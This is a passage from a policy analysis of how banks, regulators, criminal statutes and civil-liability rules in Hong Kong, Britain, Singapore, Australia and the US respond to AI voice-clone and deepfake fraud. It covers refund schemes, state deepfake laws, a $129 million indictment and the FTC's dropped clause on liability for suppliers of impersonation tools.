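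All this detection work is about customers proving their identity to a bank. It would have done little for Arup, because its employee was genuine, had authority to make payments and would have passed even the best selfie check. The guidance is much more relevant to the loan fraud that led to nine arrests, but that fraud involved about HK$200,000, a thousandth of what Arup lost.

Official statistics don't show whether these measures have worked against deepfakes. Hong Kong police knew of three deepfake fraud cases between the start of 2023 and May 2024, and recorded no deepfake-related scams in the first five months of 2026. Deepfake fraud may have declined, but police can count only the deepfakes that someone recognises. In August 2026, *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million after criminals used AI* (2026) reported that a man had transferred HK$10 million, his entire savings, after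 receiving voice messages that sounded like his father.

### The US Treasury's alert

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury to which banks report suspicious transactions, issued an alert about deepfakes on 13 November 2024. As background, FinCEN (2024) explained that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. A footnote on thefts from companies cites a CNN story about the Arup finance worker who paid out $25 million, so the agency knew of the case, but it was one example among several.

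The alert reminded banks of their existing duty to report suspicious activity and asked them to include a standard phrase in any report involving deepfakes, which makes such reports easier to find. It did not require banks to refund anyone.

FinCEN devoted most of the alert to forged identity documents. Criminals had used AI to make or alter photographs for driving licences and passports, opened accounts with the forged documents, and used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. The alert lists warning signs, such as a customer whose photograph looks much younger than the stated date of birth, or one who claims repeated technical trouble during a live video check. Other signs include the use of a webcam plug-in, which can play a recording in place of live video, and a new account whose owner withdraws money as soon as it arrives.

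These checks would protect a company like Arup only indirectly, by making it harder for thieves to open the accounts that receive the money. They would not stop thieves from using accounts that real people had opened in their own names and then sold.

### Refunds in Britain, duties in Singapore and Australia

Britain went further by requiring payment firms to refund victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has enforced this requirement since 7 October 2024, and the firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half of the refund. This gives the receiving bank, where the thief or an accomplice has an account, a financial reason to find out who its customers are.

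The scheme replaced a voluntary code, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). Between January 2024 and the start of the new rule, banks refunded 60% of the money lost. Refund rates varied widely, and Payment Expert (2026) reports a gap of 61 percentage points between the highest and lowest among the 14 largest banking groups.

In the first 18 months of the mandatory scheme, victims got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in the claims it covered, according to PSR (2026). Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. But nearly a third of the 438,300 claims people made fell outside the scheme, some because they were civil disputes rather than scams.

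Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimated the policy's effects in its first year. According to the PSR's summary, the policy reduced losses by £73 million a year, and there were nearly 35,000 fewer scams. The refund rate for all APP claims, including those outside the scheme, rose from 54% to 65%.

Frontier Economics cautioned that it had measured only short-term effects and could not draw conclusions about some long-running scams, because victims report them late. This gap is important because the investment schemes behind most AI-linked losses can run for months before the victim notices.

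The mandatory British rule covers any deception that leads someone to make a payment, and deepfakes did not cause it. The voluntary code that preceded it dated from 2019, when voice cloning was not yet a cheap consumer service. The published results are good evidence that the rule reduces payment fraud in general, but they do not show how many cloned-voice frauds it has prevented, because they do not separate frauds that used AI from those that did not.

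Singapore has focused on stopping the payment. Under its Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, the police can order a bank to restrict the account of someone they reasonably believe is about to pay a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it. The power is for people who refuse to believe they are being deceived, as Jennifer DeStefano did at first.

Singapore has also had a Shared Responsibility Framework since December 2024. A bank that neglected certain anti-fraud duties must bear the loss. If the bank met its duties but a phone company neglected its own, the phone company must pay. But the framework covers only phishing that lets a thief take money without the customer's authority, so a victim who was tricked into making the transfer herself would get nothing from it.

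In February 2025 Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework, which can cover digital platforms as well as banks and phone companies. Once the government designates an industry, companies in it must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed in these duties. In Britain, by contrast, the bank normally has to reimburse the victim even if it did nothing wrong. The British, Singaporean and Australian measures are all general laws against scams that also cover deepfakes.

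### A £10,000 transfer

Suppose a woman in Leeds gets a call from a fraudster using a clone of her son's voice. The caller claims to have crashed a hire car and to need £10,000 straight away. She sends the money through her banking app to an account at another British bank, and discovers the fraud an hour later when her son rings from work.

She reports the fraud to her bank. She does not have to prove that the voice was a clone, because the rule depends on whether someone deceived her into paying. The bank can deduct up to £100, unless she counts as vulnerable, so she should receive at least £9,900, probably within five business days. Her bank then collects half of the refund from the bank that received the money. If her bank makes the full deduction, she loses £100, each bank loses £4,950, and the company whose software cloned the voice pays nothing.

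The scheme would not have covered her if the caller had persuaded her to buy bitcoin and send it to him. It excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency transactions, as the consumer group Which? explains in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Her bank could also refuse the claim if it had evidence that she was complicit or particularly careless.

Reimbursement is also limited to £85,000 per claim, so someone who lost £120,000 could still lose at least £35,000. The PSR had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns.

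Arup would not qualify for reimbursement, because the scheme protects only individuals, small businesses and charities with an annual income below £1 million, and Arup employs more than 18,000 people. The transfers also went to accounts in Hong Kong, while the rule covers only payments within the United Kingdom. Even the maximum reimbursement of £85,000 would have covered less than half a per cent of Arup's loss.

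There is a reasonable argument for excluding large companies from the British scheme, because they can protect themselves in ways that a frightened parent cannot. They can require a second person to approve any large transfer, or have staff call the executive back on a number they already know. In *Multi million pound deepfake fraud reveals the danger posed to businesses*, Holmes thought that some form of two-step verification might have prevented the theft from Arup. But the exclusion leaves a large part of deepfake fraud outside the scheme, since thefts from businesses are among the costliest per victim.

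### Should banks pay?

The best argument for acting on payments is that it works whatever tool the thief used, whether a commercial service or an open-weight model on a home computer. The teacher's bank only needs to notice that a customer who rarely sends more than a few hundred pounds is trying to send £10,000 to an account she has never paid before. It can do this without recognising a cloned voice, so the payment will still look suspicious when voice clones are perfect.

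Making banks pay for the fraud also gives them a reason to look for these signs. The PSR reports that the firms with the most fraud before Britain's reimbursement rule took effect improved the most afterwards, and takes this as an indication that the incentive is working. That is plausible, although firms with unusually bad figures often improve somewhat anyway.

Hong Kong's government opposes making companies compensate victims. In its *LCQ3* of 24 June 2026, the commerce secretary, Algernon Yau, told legislators that such schemes were uncommon, might make people less careful and could hinder business. He also said that liability would be difficult to decide, that claims might take a long time, and that no concrete figures showed the schemes worked.

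The PSR published Frontier's figures one week later. The British experience also counters some of Yau's practical objections. He mentioned a phone company that could escape payment by showing that it had checked its customers properly. A fault-based system does require investigating such defences, but Britain avoids most of that work by making both banks pay regardless of fault, and most claims take less than a week.

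Hong Kong's fraud losses fell by about 11% in 2025, to HK$8.1 billion, without a refund scheme. A fall in fraud after a country introduces refunds therefore does not by itself show that the refunds caused it. Frontier tried to isolate the policy's effect, which makes its estimate more useful than a simple comparison, but the estimate covers only one year in one country.

The PSR says it has found no sign that the prospect of a refund makes customers careless, a reasonable worry because people with insurance sometimes take more risks. It notes that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is weak evidence because it measures how often banks established serious carelessness, not how careful people were. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* describes a regulator's survey of more than 1,500 adults, in which victims who got their money back felt more vigilant afterwards,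 though they may not have acted that way. The estimated fall in the number of scams is more convincing, because widespread carelessness should have raised it. It also seems unlikely that a mother who believes her daughter is in jail would stop to consider whether her bank will refund her.

Cost is a more serious objection. Refunds move losses from victims to banks, which may pass them on to other customers. Banks also have to spend money on handling claims and preventing fraud. Frontier estimated that the benefits exceeded the costs by £17 million to £29 million in the short term. That is a fairly small margin for a national scheme, though Frontier considers the estimate conservative.

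Banks that look harder for fraud will also delay some honest payments, which can cause serious problems for someone buying a house. HKMA (2025) has told Hong Kong's banks to explain any "cooling-off" periods to customers in plain language. Delays can prevent very large losses, though. Arup's employee made his transfers over several days, so if a hold on the first one had led him to call London, he might never have made the other 14. But he believed he was working on a secret deal for his boss, so if the bank had asked him whether the payment was genuine, he would probably have said yes.

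Banks also object to paying for frauds that other companies help to spread. The PSR's managing director, David Geale, has called for "a step-change" from technology and phone companies, and the regulator has promised to publish data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use to find victims. Australia's law can already cover some of those platforms. None of these schemes makes a company pay on the grounds that its software cloned the voice. Holmes suggested that businesses in Arup's position might seek compensation from the technology providers, which would require a court to find the providers liable.

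## Criminal statutes and prosecutions

Payment rules can stop a transfer or shift the loss, while criminal law targets the thief. By July 2026, 49 of the 50 US states had passed at least one law on deepfakes, according to a count for the legislation tracker Ballotpedia (Ryan, 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). Few of these laws concern fraud. When federal prosecutors in New York announced a $129 million AI impersonation case in November 2026, they relied entirely on offences that predate consumer voice cloning.

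### What the deepfake laws are about

Most of the laws deal with sexual images. Forty-eight states have laws on pornographic deepfakes, and 33 have passed laws on political deepfakes, though two of those political deepfake laws are no longer in effect. Ryan gives no figure for laws on deepfake fraud.

Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) sorts the 64 deepfake laws that states adopted between January and 10 July 2025 by subject. The three most common subjects were sexual material (42 laws), technology companies (nine) and political messages (eight), so at most eight laws can have fallen into the category for consumer protection, fraud and extortion.

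*Criminalizing Deepfakes* (Fichtner and Strader, 2026), which covers only criminal law, identifies 89 state measures enacted between January 2018 and May 2025. Two of its four categories cover sexual deepfakes, one covers elections, and the fourth, "other emerging uses", includes fraud and commercial impersonation.

DU CAID, which tracks state bills, puts those on fraud in a general group with defamation and commercial impersonation. This is the largest group, but a smaller share of its bills pass, which DU CAID attributes to their broad scope. Bills on intimate images pass more often because the harm is concrete and the victims are easy to identify. Another likely reason is that fraud was already a crime everywhere, while making a fake nude picture of an adult often was not.

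### Three state offences

A deepfake offence consists of a forbidden act, a required state of mind, a penalty and a list of exemptions. The New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* (2024), the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 40* and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) define these quite differently.

| | New Hampshire | New Jersey | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
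| In force | January 2025 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Forbidden act | Creating, distributing or presenting a deepfake of an identifiable person | Creating deceptive media, or soliciting, disclosing or using it | Creating a forged likeness and distributing it as genuine |
| State of mind | Purpose of harming the person depicted | Purpose of furthering any crime, or knowledge that someone else will use the fake for one | Intent to defraud or injure anyone, or to help someone else do so |
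| Longest prison term | 7 years | 5 years, added to the sentence for the underlying crime | 7 years if part of a fraud or theft |
| Exemption for AI companies | Only for content that someone else provided | Conditional | Unconditional |

Whether a statute covers a voice-cloning scam depends most on the state of mind it requires. The people who called Sharon Brightwell imitated her daughter to take $15,000 from Brightwell. Pennsylvania's offence would cover this because an intent to defraud "anyone" is enough, and New Jersey's would because theft is a crime. But New Hampshire requires a purpose of harming the person whose face or voice was copied, and the callers probably had no interest in harming the daughter. A prosecutor could point out that they accused the daughter of hitting a pregnant woman, but they did so to get her mother's money.

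The same difficulty arises when a deepfake impersonates a finance chief, because the company, not the executive, loses the money. Despite its title, New Hampshire's law is better suited to blackmail, or to cases where a thief imitates a bank customer and empties that customer's account. It also creates a separate felony for deepfakes that lead to someone's arrest.

The definitions cause smaller problems. New Hampshire and New Jersey both exclude impersonations that depend mainly on human skill, so a scammer who hires a woman to cry on the phone does not commit the new offence. Pennsylvania's law refers to an "audio recording" of a voice, which fits a generated voicemail, but a thief who used voice conversion during a live call could argue that there was no recording.

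New Jersey's *Chapter 40* sets unusual penalties for making or using a deepfake to further another crime. The judge must add the sentence for the deepfake to the sentence for the other crime, such as theft, whereas courts can often merge convictions for overlapping crimes or let the sentences run at the same time. The judge can also impose a fine of up to $30,000, and the victim can sue without waiting for a conviction.

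New Hampshire also allows private lawsuits and bars anyone who has used deepfakes fraudulently from registering as a lobbyist, according to Akin Gump's *New Hampshire Imposes New Regulations on AI and Criminalizes Deepfakes* (2024). Pennsylvania treats the basic offence as a misdemeanour, for which Crowell & Moring's *Forged Faces, Real Liability* gives a fine of $1,500 to $10,000. The offence is a felony when it is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal. Defendants in Pennsylvania can avoid conviction by showing that they took reasonable steps to tell the audience that the likeness was fake, which a fraudster would not do.

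### How the state laws treat tool makers

Pennsylvania exempts "a provider or developer of any technology" used to make the fake, regardless of what the company knew. Read literally, the exemption would protect even a service built for scammers from this charge, although prosecutors could still accuse its operators of conspiring in the thefts.

New Jersey's narrower exemption covers a commercial AI developer or provider only if it does not count as a publisher, speaker or "information content provider" under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. An information content provider is anyone even partly responsible for creating the material. A cloning service may well meet that definition because it turns a user's script into speech, and it would then lose the exemption.

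Losing it would make little difference to the company, because the New Jersey offence applies only to a "natural person", which excludes corporations. An individual who sells clones could be guilty if he knew a buyer would use one in a crime. The law also treats advertising the ability to make a fake as soliciting one, so it could cover someone who offers cloned voices to scammers in a chat group. It is unlikely to cover the managers of a mainstream company, who do not know what a particular customer is planning.

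New Hampshire protects online services from liability only for content that someone else provided. A company whose software generated the audio might not be protected, but it would rarely have the harmful purpose the offence requires.

Deepfake scams clearly led to Pennsylvania's digital forgery law. Pennsylvania Senate Republicans, the sponsor's party, announced its passage in *Pennycuick Bill Targeting Rise of Deepfake Scams Signed into Law*. Senator Pennycuick's *Pennycuick Bill Targeting Rise of Deepfake Scams Approved by Senate* quotes Senator Kane, who cited fraud losses in the hundreds of millions to justify the bill. Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Digital Forgery Law Targets AI Scams and Financial Exploitation* (2025) uses a grandchild's faked voice to illustrate the new felony.

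Sexual images influenced New Jersey's deepfake legislation more than voice-cloning scams did. Government Technology reports that male classmates' deepfakes of Francesca Mani and other girls at Westfield High School helped spur the legislation. The legislature's findings mention sexual abuse, political messages and harassment, but not calls from fake relatives.

BillSponsor's *New Hampshire House Bill 1432* (2024) dates the first action on the bill to 6 December 2023, more than six weeks before the Biden robocall. The robocall, to which Guidry linked the bill in *New Hampshire AI Legislation*, therefore cannot have been its origin, though it may have helped the bill pass.

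### What Congress has done

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, was the first federal law to criminalise a harmful use of deepfakes. It covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, posted without the consent of the person shown. Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* explains that the Act created criminal penalties and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid notice. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

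None of this would apply to a scammer who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money. The Act does show that Congress is willing to impose a duty on companies as well as offenders, but only on companies that host the images, not on those whose tools generate them. States may go further on sexual deepfakes. MultiState, which tracks state legislatures, expected bills in 2026 to target AI platforms as well as their users.

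Two federal bills address fraud. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act would raise the penalties for fraud and money laundering committed with AI. The QUIET Act would make robocallers disclose AI voices and would double the maximum penalties for using AI to impersonate someone in order to defraud. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026, and it is unclear how close either is to a vote. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends in early January will lapse. A Senate committee advanced the NO FAKES bill in June (PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026)), but that bill covers unauthorised AI replicas of people in general.

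### The $129 million indictment

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, 41, Sharon Hazan, 54, and Guy Sheetrit, 42. The Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) accuses the men of using "super intelligence" to defraud companies all over the world. Federal documents from late 2026 use that term for any kind of artificial intelligence, so it doesn't indicate how powerful the software was. No court has tested the charges.

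Kapko (2026), in *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*, describes the alleged method. The group picked out employees with the authority to make large transfers. An employee would receive an email through an electronic-signature service, apparently from the company's chief executive, about a confidential transaction. The employee had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and then contact another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major international law firm. The firms allegedly included some of the 50 largest in the world.

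According to Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, the fraudsters followed up with phone or video calls using AI-generated voices and, in some cases, faces. They then told the employee where to send the money. The accounts were in at least nine countries, including the United States, Spain, Singapore and China, and the group allegedly converted the proceeds to cryptocurrency.

The scheme resembles the theft from Arup, which also began with a secret transaction and a fake executive, but it added a false lawyer. Signing a non-disclosure agreement discourages an employee from asking colleagues about the deal, and an employee with doubts can ask the lawyer, who will always confirm it.

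Prosecutors say the men targeted thousands of companies between July 2024 and February 2026 and stole about $129 million. A British financial technology company lost almost $11.6 million, the largest sum Kapko lists. Other victims include a pet food company in Florida ($5.2 million), hospital systems in Missouri ($4.8 million) and California (nearly $3 million), a mutual fund company in Massachusetts ($4.6 million) and a bank in Rhode Island (nearly $2.7 million).

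Accounts differ on whether a New York investment firm lost money. Kapko reports a loss of $2.8 million, but Edelson reports that the firm's operations department stopped the $2.85 million payment at the last moment, after an employee had authorised it. If Edelson is right, a second check of the kind Arup lacked prevented the loss.

The alleged total is more than four times what the FBI recorded for AI-linked business email compromise in 2025. The figures are not directly comparable because the indictment covers a longer period and includes foreign victims, but the difference is another sign that the FBI's count may be too low.

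Spanish authorities arrested Soall on 17 June and Hazan on 5 August, and British authorities arrested Sheetrit on 7 September. American requests for their extradition are pending. Soall is accused of impersonating British lawyers, reading from a handwritten script. Hazan allegedly handled much of the money and boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. In 2008, a court in New York convicted him of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Sheetrit is also accused of laundering money, but his lawyers told CyberScoop that he "has no connection to this matter".

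Each man faces seven counts: one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, one of wire fraud, two of aggravated identity theft, one of conspiracy to launder money and two of money laundering. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists maximum sentences of two years for each identity theft count and 20 years for each of the others, or 104 years in total.

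None of these offences requires proof that anyone used AI. Wire fraud is a scheme to get money through lies sent by phone, internet or a similar channel, so the government has to prove the scheme and the lies but not how the defendants produced the voices. This could be important for Soall's part, because an employee who had never spoken to the lawyer did not know what he sounded like, and an ordinary actor might have worked as well as a clone.

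As Bot Mutiny points out, the announcement does not name the software either. It therefore does not show whether the men allegedly used a commercial service, whose operator might have noticed them, or an open-weight model on their own computers.

### The federal drive against scams

Federal prosecutors have also been pursuing scams on a much larger scale. On 6 March 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14390, which directed a government-wide crackdown. The Justice Department (2026) reported that by 24 November its prosecutors had taken action in more than 400 cases against more than 800 defendants.

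"Action" here includes new charges, extraditions, guilty verdicts and sentences, so the department has not convicted 800 people since March. A sentence passed in April could count even if the case was several years old. American agents also helped police in more than ten countries raid scam call centres and compounds. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said the bureau had seized nearly $17 billion and prevented more than $690 million in losses. The seizures equal about four fifths of the losses Americans reported in 2025, though seized money does not automatically return to victims.

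These totals do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not, and there appears to be no public count of the AI cases. Such a count would be hard to produce because prosecutors who charge wire fraud do not have to establish whether a voice was synthetic. The crackdown may well have caught people who used cloned voices, but its results cannot show how well the government is dealing with deepfake fraud.

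As part of the same effort, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security announced the Threat Disruption Center on 19 November. Its staff will sort through victims' complaints, map criminal networks and share intelligence with companies almost immediately. Greig (2026), in *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*, reports that the center had already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites, identified 101 new fraud networks to investigate and added more than 6,600 cryptocurrency addresses to a screening network.

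The center can help without identifying a thief, because a company that receives a warning can pause a payment or close an account under its own terms of service while the police investigate. But companies take part voluntarily. The ones Greig mentions provide social media, web hosting, domain names, cryptocurrency services and banking. Greig does not mention voice-cloning companies, although their records might show who copied an executive's voice.

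### Whether the new offences add anything

The New York indictment is a strong argument that existing law is enough. Wire fraud alone carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for New Jersey's deepfake offence. Hong Kong's government used similar reasoning when it relied on its ordinary fraud offence. Older laws sometimes leave gaps, as may have happened when a jury acquitted Steve Kramer of voter suppression, but fraud and theft laws closely fit cloned-voice scams.

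A new offence does not make a foreign offender any easier to find or arrest, and the older charges may make extradition easier, because countries normally extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places. Fraud and money laundering are crimes in Spain and Britain, but a defendant might argue that "digital forgery" has no equivalent there. The three arrests show that foreign suspects can sometimes be arrested, at least in countries that cooperate with the United States. Where cooperation is poor, the US government uses other methods, such as sanctions. On the day it announced the Threat Disruption Center, it sanctioned scam operators in Myanmar and affiliates of a Cambodian company accused of running scam centres.

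New Jersey's legislature found that deepfakes were so easy to make, and the harm so lasting, that they warranted "more severe consequences". Supporters of the new laws hope that heavier penalties will deter people, but longer sentences deter only those who expect to be caught. Whoever telephoned Brightwell had little reason to expect that, so an extra five years under New Jersey law would hardly have deterred them.

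The case for heavier sentences is stronger if the aim is punishment. Copying a daughter's voice to terrify her mother seems worse than sending a false invoice to steal the same amount, and New Jersey's law makes the sentence reflect that difference. The federal aggravated identity theft law already does something similar by adding two years when an offender uses a real person's identity in certain crimes, whether or not AI was involved.

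The new offences can be easier to prove in one way, since the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the victim lost anything. They would have fit the case of Jennifer DeStefano, who sent no money. The police already had a suitable law, because threatening to harm a child for ransom was a serious crime, but a felony that plainly described her experience might have been harder for them to dismiss.

The new offences are harder to prove in one respect, because the prosecutor has to show that a computer produced the voice. No such proof exists in DeStefano's case or Brightwell's. A sensible prosecutor would charge theft or extortion and add the deepfake offence only after finding the software or the audio files. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, said the state's law "adds another tool to our chest", which seems fair, since it provides an extra charge in cases that investigators have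 already solved.

Because the Constitution protects free speech, legislatures can't easily make these laws more useful by broadening them. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* recounts that in August 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, after earlier calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". A law that requires intent to defraud is much safer from such challenges, but that requirement makes it overlap with existing fraud laws.

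Convictions would be the best evidence of the new laws' value, but the three state offences took effect in 2025, so few cases could have reached a verdict yet. It is unclear how often prosecutors have used them.

The clearest addition to the law covers people who make fakes for others. Usually, a helper is guilty as an accomplice only if he wanted the crime to succeed, but in New Jersey it is now enough that he knew what the fake was for. A freelancer who clones an executive's voice for $150, knowing that the customer means to trick the accounts department, commits a crime even if he doesn't care whether the trick works. It is not a crime for a company to sell the same service to thousands of strangers if it never learns what they do with it.

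## Attempts to make tool makers liable

Criminal law rarely applies to companies that sell voice cloning to the public, so American regulators, legislators and private plaintiffs have tried to make these companies liable under civil law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, made the proposal that dealt most directly with fraud. It put the proposal forward twice but dropped it both times.

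### The FTC's impersonation rule

The FTC Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, so posing as the tax office or a well-known company to get money was already illegal. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's usual way of getting refunds for victims. The agency can still sue for refunds and civil penalties when someone breaks a specific rule, so in December 2021 it began work on a rule against impersonating governments and businesses.

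The October 2022 draft would also have prohibited anyone from providing the "means and instrumentalities" of an impersonation, which are the goods or services someone else uses to deceive people. The clause had no standard for what a supplier had to know, or have reason to know, about the misuse before becoming liable, so read literally, it could have covered a shop that sold a scammer a printer.

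The FTC's final rule, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), summarises more than 20 comments on this clause. A few supporters pointed out that many scammers live beyond the reach of American courts but buy services from American companies, such as payment processors. Most commenters liked the idea but worried that it would punish innocent suppliers. USTelecom, a trade association for broadband companies, wanted the clause limited to suppliers that knew or had reason to expect the misuse.

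The cable industry's association wanted a much narrower clause, under which a supplier would be liable only if it provided something deceptive, such as a false claim or a counterfeit item, and actually knew that someone would use it for impersonation. A voice-cloning company could argue that its software is not deceptive because it is what the company advertises, though a victim might argue that a cloned voice is a counterfeit item.

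The worry about innocent suppliers was fair but slightly overstated. To collect civil penalties, the FTC must show that a defendant knew its conduct was illegal, or that the circumstances made the illegality plain. It can get refunds without showing this, so an unwitting supplier could still have faced a large bill.

The FTC adopted the rule on 15 February 2024 without the supplier clause. It said that the clause needed more analysis and that it knew of no other rule with such a clause. On the same day it proposed a revised version that would cover the impersonation of individuals, and suppliers who knew or had reason to know that others would use their goods or services for illegal impersonation. A company has "reason to know" something if a sensible business with the same information would have concluded it, even if nobody at the company did.

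The FTC justified this second proposal partly by citing a surge in complaints about impersonation and warning that deepfakes could make the problem much worse. It gave "an AI platform that creates images, video, or text" as an example of a supplier. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024), by the FTC's chair at the time, explicitly named developers. It gave the hypothetical example of a developer who knew, or should have known, that scammers would use a tool designed to make deepfakes of tax officials. Such a tool has hardly any honest use, so this is an easier case than a general voice-cloning service, which has many.

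### Why the FTC dropped the supplier clause

Six organisations asked for a hearing and disputed the supplier clause, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. They included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in generative AI, and TechNet, a network of technology executives. Several argued that the clause would require companies to look for misuse of their products, which would cost money and discourage useful inventions. TechFreedom, a think tank, questioned both the "reason to know" standard and whether the rule could apply to AI tools protected by Section 230. The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, argued that the FTC had not identified any supplier that passed on a false statement, which the institute considered a necessary part of the offence.

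The FTC had said that the proposal would not change what was legal and would impose no compliance costs. The first claim is defensible, because the agency already treated supplying the means of deception as illegal under the FTC Act. The second is hard to believe, because a company that can be penalised for ignoring warnings will pay people to read them. Unless companies did so, the clause would have achieved little.

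The agency never answered these objections. Instead, on 26 December 2024 it announced that it would not proceed with the supplier clause "at this time". A likely reason is that the FTC wanted to save the less controversial half of the proposal, which covered the impersonation of individuals. Both a16z and the Software & Information Industry Association supported that half, and the agency scheduled a hearing on it for 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. The change of administration cannot explain the decision, because Khan was still chair at the time.

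The FTC does not appear to have adopted even that part. In the proposal, it raised the possibility of renaming the rule, but it was still using the old title in September 2026. However, the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* for 2026 lists the impersonation rule among current rulemakings, so the subject remains open.

The rule in force covers a thief who poses as a company's finance chief, because its definition of company officers includes executives and employees. It does not cover the caller who imitated Sharon Brightwell's daughter. That call was still illegal under the FTC Act and ordinary fraud law, but the FTC would find it harder to recover Brightwell's money.

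The FTC has used the rule against impostors. In October 2026, it announced that it had won more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect and had taken down 19 websites that impersonated the agency, according to Newsroom America. That is about 3% of the $2.7 billion that Khan said consumers reported losing to impostors in 2023 alone. The announcement does not separate cases that involved AI.

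In September 2024, without waiting for a rule, the FTC also accused Rytr, the supplier of a generative AI writing tool, of providing the means to produce fake consumer reviews. Rytr settled, but two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC cancelled the order against Rytr. A voice-cloning company would therefore have little reason to expect a similar case from the present commission.

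The FTC has since turned to online platforms. On 24 September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to update the impersonation rule to address their role (FTC, 2026). It is concerned that the way platforms optimise advertising may help scams find victims, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026). The agency did not propose specific changes, and the comment period ran until 30 November, according to PolicyRisk's *FTC Keeps Mail Scams in Check with Rule Renewal*. A new rule is probably years away, since the original took more than two years from first notice to adoption.

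Starting with advertising makes sense as a way to reduce losses, because the investment schemes behind most AI-linked losses often begin with an advertisement. But it would not cover the companies that generate the fake celebrities in those advertisements. The FTC wants its rules "narrowly tailored" to avoid hindering innovation, and by February 2026 courts had struck down three of its recent major rules. Both are reasons to doubt it will soon revive a broad clause on suppliers.

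### Laws written for performers

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which Governor Bill Lee signed in March 2024, includes a clause on tools. Musicians and record companies feared that people would use software to imitate singers without paying them, and the legislature responded by adding the voice to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. The Act protects everyone's voice, but fraud against families was not the legislators' main concern.

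The Act lets people sue anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. On the narrower of two plausible readings, the tool's main purpose must be unauthorised copying, as with a website that offers clones of fifty country stars without their consent. This reading would not cover a general cloning service, because most of its customers may be copying their own voices or those of people they have hired.

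On the broad reading, a company is liable if its tool mainly produces people's voices and produced the voice in question without permission. This would cover a specialised cloning service but not an all-purpose AI assistant that can also speak. The narrow reading seems better, since the broad one would make a company liable for a single customer's lie about consent, however careful the company had been. A court could still prefer the broad reading.

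The NO FAKES bill in Congress would create a national right to control AI replicas of one's voice and appearance. The version that senators introduced in April 2025 covers products and services "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. The requirement that the people be specifically identified makes it narrower than the Tennessee clause. An app sold as a way to sound like one particular singer would fit this description, but software that clones whatever recording a customer uploads may not, because it isn't designed to replicate anyone in particular.

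Congress used the same phrase, "primarily designed", in a 1998 law against devices for breaking copy protection. That law separately covers devices with little other commercial use and devices that companies market for breaking protection, which suggests that "primarily designed" refers to what the maker set out to build. Evidence that some buyers misuse a product would not usually be enough to prove that.

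After the Senate committee's vote in June 2026, the bill still had to pass both chambers before the present Congress ends.

Brightwell, who lost the money, would have no claim under either measure, even if a court applied it to a cloning company. The right belongs to the person whose voice was copied, so her daughter could sue.

### Suits against voice companies

Voice actors have had some success in court. Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, which sells synthetic voices, in New York. They alleged that Lovo had hired them anonymously through Fiverr, a freelancing website, and had assured them that their recordings were for research or internal use. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. They later discovered that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under invented names.

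In July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken dismissed the trademark claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo* because the actors' voices were what they sold, not a mark identifying who had made a product. He also dismissed most of the copyright claims. Copyright in a sound recording doesn't prevent someone from making new sounds that imitate it, and the actors had not explained clearly enough how training the model infringed their rights. Sage could still pursue a narrower claim about Lovo's use of her original recordings.

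The claims for breach of contract and violation of New York's consumer protection laws survived because the actors had plausibly alleged that Lovo broke its promises about the recordings. So did the claim under a New York privacy law that forbids the commercial use of a person's voice without written consent. Lovo argued that the law didn't cover digital clones, but Oetken disagreed. He decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, and did not find that Lovo had broken the law.

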